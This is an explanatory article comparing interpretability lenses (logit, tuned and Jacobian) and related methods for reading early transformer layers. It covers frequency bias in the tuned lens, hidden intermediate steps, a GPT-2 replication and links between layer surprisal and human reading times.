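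Gupta and colleagues also conclude that function words need fewer layers than content words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. But if the early readout is "the" by default, it will be right early whenever the final prediction is "the". The researchers got similar results when they recorded the layer after which a token kept its rank, but this measure has the same problem, because a default that matches the final prediction can stay the same throughout.

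### Whether the guess comes from the model or the lens

These results come from the tuned lens. When Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens instead, most of the top tokens in the early layers were outside the thousand most common.

The logit lens relies on the assumption that an early layer represents "Rome" along the same direction as the last layer. For example, in a residual stream with only two dimensions, layer 3 might represent "Rome" along the first axis, and later layers might move it to the second, where the unembedding column for "Rome" lies. The dot product with that column would then be zero at layer 3, so the lens would miss "Rome" there.

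*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence from the tuned lens paper that, in real models, the statistical patterns of two states differ more when more layers separate them. Logit-lens readouts also favour some tokens over others, and the lens fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT. A failed readout would usually produce a rare token, because nearly all tokens in a vocabulary are rare.

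The tuned lens adds a correction at each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Researchers train the matrix A and the vector b to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the two-axis example, A could map the first axis onto the second, so that the unembedding can produce "Rome".

The vector b is a problem, however, because it is the same for every text. If A leaves the state unchanged, a token with unembedding column u gets the score u·h + u·b (ignoring rescaling). When the lens can't decode anything useful from h, training can still improve its predictions by setting b so that each token gets roughly its average probability. Frequent tokens will then rank first even if the model's state contains no guess.

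*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, A had almost no effect, and once the researchers removed b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. They conclude that the tuned lens's advantage in those layers comes entirely from the constant b, and so not from the text.

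Gupta and colleagues tested their lens for bias and concluded that the frequent tokens reflect what the early states contain. In one test, they compared the average probability the lens assigned to each token with the average in the model's final predictions, and the two matched. But a lens that always assigned each token its average final probability, regardless of the text, would pass this test perfectly.

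Another test used a new lens, trained with "the" at a thousandth of its normal weight. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in Pythia's early layers. This is better evidence, because the weight of "the" in training is now unlikely to be the only reason it ranks first. But a constant that favours common words in general could still raise its score.

They also argue that a biased lens would favour frequent tokens at every layer, which theirs doesn't. But a lens needs to rely on averages only where it can't decode the state, so we would expect the bias to fade as the states become easier to decode.

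In an experiment without a lens, they copied the state at the position where Pythia answers a question about sentiment into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but when they patched later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The early state therefore hadn't determined the type of answer, which later layers could still get from the rest of the prompt. This supports the idea that early predictions are provisional, but it doesn't show that the model makes frequency-based guesses or uses them.

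Removing b from the lenses for these four models would test this directly. If the frequent tokens disappeared from the early layers, the guesses would come from the lens. They seem likely to disappear if A has as little effect in these models as in Claude, because the readouts without b would then be close to the logit lens's, which are mostly rare tokens.

### Following a small change to the output

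Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, which gets its conversion from the model's own computation instead of training one to match the final prediction. They ask how the final state would change if the state at one layer and position changed slightly. The Jacobian is a matrix that answers this for every possible small change. It differs from text to text, so they average it over 1,000 stretches of text of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix for each layer:

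Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(U norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here hₗ(t) is the state at layer l and position t, and U is the unembedding. The average includes later positions t′ because a change at one token can affect later tokens through attention. If Jₗ left every state unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

In the two-axis example, a small change along the first axis at layer 3 moves the final state along the second, so J converts between the axes, which the logit lens does not do. J also has no learned constant like b. Averaging is meant to keep what a state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, and to drop effects that depend on one context.

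The lens can show intermediate steps that never appear in the output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and in the middle layers the lens shows "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component of the state for an "ant" component, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the answer that fit the new intermediate step 70% of the time, so the model uses these components.

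*J-Space* (2026) gives an example with a similar prompt in the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" ranks first in the Jacobian lens at layers 22 to 24, but the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

The tuned lens tends to miss hidden steps because it is trained to predict the final token. On a prompt that Sonnet answers with "red" after working out "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On six kinds of prompt with a known hidden step, the Jacobian lens found the step most reliably and the tuned lens least.

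### A mostly blank first third

All these successes come from well above the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, numbered from 0 to 100 as percentages of depth. Before layer 38, the lens's top words are mostly noise and almost never match the model's next token. The directions the lens assigns to different words also lie close together in a small part of the stream.

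By analogy with the brain, the researchers call these layers "sensory", the layers from about 38 to 92 the "workspace", and the last few "motor". The last layer they sampled before 38 was 33, so the boundary lies between layers 33 and 38. The sampling also makes the change look sharper than it is. The sensory range includes every layer that counts as early. Its name reflects its position before the workspace, and the lens reveals little about what these layers do.

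Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know why the readouts from the early layers are blank. These layers may not yet have formed anything the model could put into words, or they may contain such information in a form the lens can't read, because the averaged Jacobian has to stand in for so many later layers.

They did find a change near the same depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and measured whether the resulting state was closer to that of one country or the other. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly as the proportions changed, but from layer 38 onward it switched sharply from one country to the other.

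This suggests that the boundary is real, but the early layers may still have contributed to the choice between the countries. The running sum there still includes the blended embedding. If that embedding makes up most of the sum, the sum will change fairly smoothly even if the early layers' own contributions have already switched.

Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to recover most split words from states about a fifth of the way up Llama 2-7B, which suggests that a lens can miss words in early layers. Patchscopes uses the model's own remaining layers, including computations that the Jacobian lens leaves out by using a single averaged matrix. Applying both methods to the same early states would show how much the Jacobian lens misses.

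A model can also use information that never appears in the lens readouts. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to continue text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readouts. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing the components for numbers in the forties with components for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

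The researchers also compared the lens with features from sparse autoencoders. The lens captured little of most features, and those it missed mainly concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping. The readouts may therefore never show that the model has marked "keys" as plural or recorded that the preceding token was "Aunt".

### Effects that disappear from the Jacobian lens

Clean-up should make some early work show up only weakly in this lens. Suppose an early head writes a vector v, and later layers remove 90% of whatever the head writes. A small change along v then reaches the final state at a tenth of its size, so the lens gives the word that v points to a tenth of the score it would have without clean-up, no matter how much the layers in between used v.

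What those layers computed from v can still show up, but under other words. If they consistently turn v into another vector w, the conversion is

Jv = 0.1v + w

and the lens also shows the words that w promotes. The logit lens would instead show v at full strength and nothing of w. For the head in gelu-4l that favours "bottom" in almost any text, the logit lens should give a better idea of what the head wrote, and the Jacobian lens a better idea of how much reaches the output.

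Averaging can also hide w. Suppose an early layer marks the end of a word, and a later head uses the mark to decide what to copy. The mark might help promote "Rome" in one text and "are" in another. Averaged over a thousand texts, these effects would spread across so many words that none would stand out, even if the model's prediction depended on the mark every time.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately within each one. This might help because effects that cancel in an average over all texts could remain in an average over similar states.

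### A disappointing test on GPT-2

In an independent replication attempt on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model predicted next. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, by one place in the ranking.

The replication first computed the Jacobian from 30 texts, far fewer than the original 1,000, but using 150 made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a lens computed from 10 texts beat the other lenses in Sonnet, though on a different task. The poor result therefore doesn't seem to come from using too little text.

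A better explanation is that next-token recovery is the wrong test for this lens. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result in Claude, where the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's next-token predictions less than the other lenses did through most of the layers. They consider this an advantage, because they designed the lens to find what the model is working with. In the example about legs, a lens that ranks "spider" first has found the intermediate step but fails the next-token test, because the next token is "8".

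A lens can also score well on the test by listing common words. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the lens won at 7 of the 11 layers in GPT-2 small. But it produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas. The results for frequent words in Pythia's first layer have a similar problem, because a lens that decodes nothing can still get a reasonable score by choosing common tokens.

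On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one. This result is harder to dismiss than the first because the lens's average includes effects on later positions. But the test still counts only words that appear in the text, so it would also miss a hidden step such as "spider".

A fairer replication would use two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly, if the smaller models can answer enough of them. The tuned lens paper also found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which makes it a strong competitor. Until someone runs such a test, there is little reason to prefer the Jacobian lens for small models. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and left open whether smaller ones have a similar workspace.

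### Early readouts and human reading times

An early readout can be a poor prediction of the next word and still be informative. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used early readouts to predict how long people take to read each word. Their measure was surprisal,

surprisal = −log p(word | context)

which is higher for less expected words. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3.

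The researchers calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. They then measured how much each layer's surprisal improved a statistical model of reading times that already included word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words. The table shows the average improvement with the logit lens, measured as the gain in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000.

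| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration (Dundee corpus) | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading (Natural Stories) | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task (Natural Stories) | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Gaze duration is the time a reader's eyes stay on a word before moving to another. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see the next word. In the maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. This takes longer and requires them to use more context. The quick measures fit the earlier layers best, and the maze task fits the last ones.

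Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers resemble quick reading because both use limited context. In support, they found that surprisal from early layers was similar to surprisal from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. The similarity declined steadily with depth.

That finding also suggests a simpler explanation. The statistical model of reading times included how common each word is but not how often it follows the preceding word, so early layers may improve the fit just by supplying that missing statistic. Adding bigram surprisal to the baseline would show whether they contribute anything more.

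The choice of lens also affected which layers best fitted one dataset of N400 responses, brain signals that peak about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. With the logit lens, the first fifth of the layers fitted best, with a gain of 57.5. With the tuned lens, available for only 14 of the models, the last fifth fitted best, and the gain in the first fifth was 11.3. The link between quick measures and early layers is also weaker outside English. In tests with multilingual models and gaze data from 13 languages, the best layers tended to be deeper.

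### Information that is decodable but has little effect

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines the gap between what can be decoded from a model about its conversation partner's expertise and what the model uses. The model has to infer this expertise gradually. The study used one model and synthetic dialogues in which characters played by a model, at four levels of expertise, planned research.

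Expertise was easiest to decode in the early layers, and decoding fell to near chance before the middle of the network. The researchers then used patching to insert the difference between levels of expertise and measured its effect on a readout at a fixed late layer. The readout barely changed when they patched the layer where decoding worked best, but past the midpoint the difference reached the readout almost completely, an effect more than ten times larger.

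The late result is unsurprising because few layers remained to change the inserted difference. It also concerns an internal readout, so it doesn't directly show that the model would have replied differently.

The effect in the early layers may be weak because the probe detected vocabulary, which probably differs between experts and beginners, instead of an inference about the partner. Later layers may also have restored the original level of expertise from the rest of the conversation, as can happen after early swaps of word meaning. Or the model may use the early information in a way that this late readout doesn't measure.

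If a change at an early layer has so little effect, the Jacobian lens should miss it too. The lens measures the average effect of a small change over many texts, much as patching measures the effect of a larger change in one text. A linear probe doesn't have this limitation, because it tests only for a pattern in the state.

### Choosing a method for an early layer

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, similarly distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate which token comes next, from the Jacobian lens, which describes how a state influences what the model may output. All three describe a state in terms of single tokens, which is awkward when an early state represents a whole phrase or a grammatical property.

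| Question | Suitable method | Main risk in early layers |
|---|---|---|
| What would the model predict if it stopped here? | Logit lens | The state may not be in a form that the unembedding can read |
| How well can a simple conversion predict the final output from this state? | Tuned lens, compared with a version that has only the constant b | Common words can come from the lens itself |
| What does this state generally dispose the model to say? | Jacobian lens | Readouts are mostly noise in the first third, at least in Claude |
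| Have the fragments formed a word? | Patchscopes, or comparison with the intact word | Later layers may do some of the work in Patchscopes, and many words have no intact form |
| Is a known property present? | Linear probe | The model may not use it |
| Does the model use it? | Ablation or activation patching | Other components may compensate or restore it |

To study how a model handles "Colosseum", for example, a researcher could first use Patchscopes to check whether the state on the word's last fragment already contains the whole name. Activation patching could then show whether the answer "Rome" depends on that state. A lens would be more useful in later layers, where "Rome" might begin to appear.
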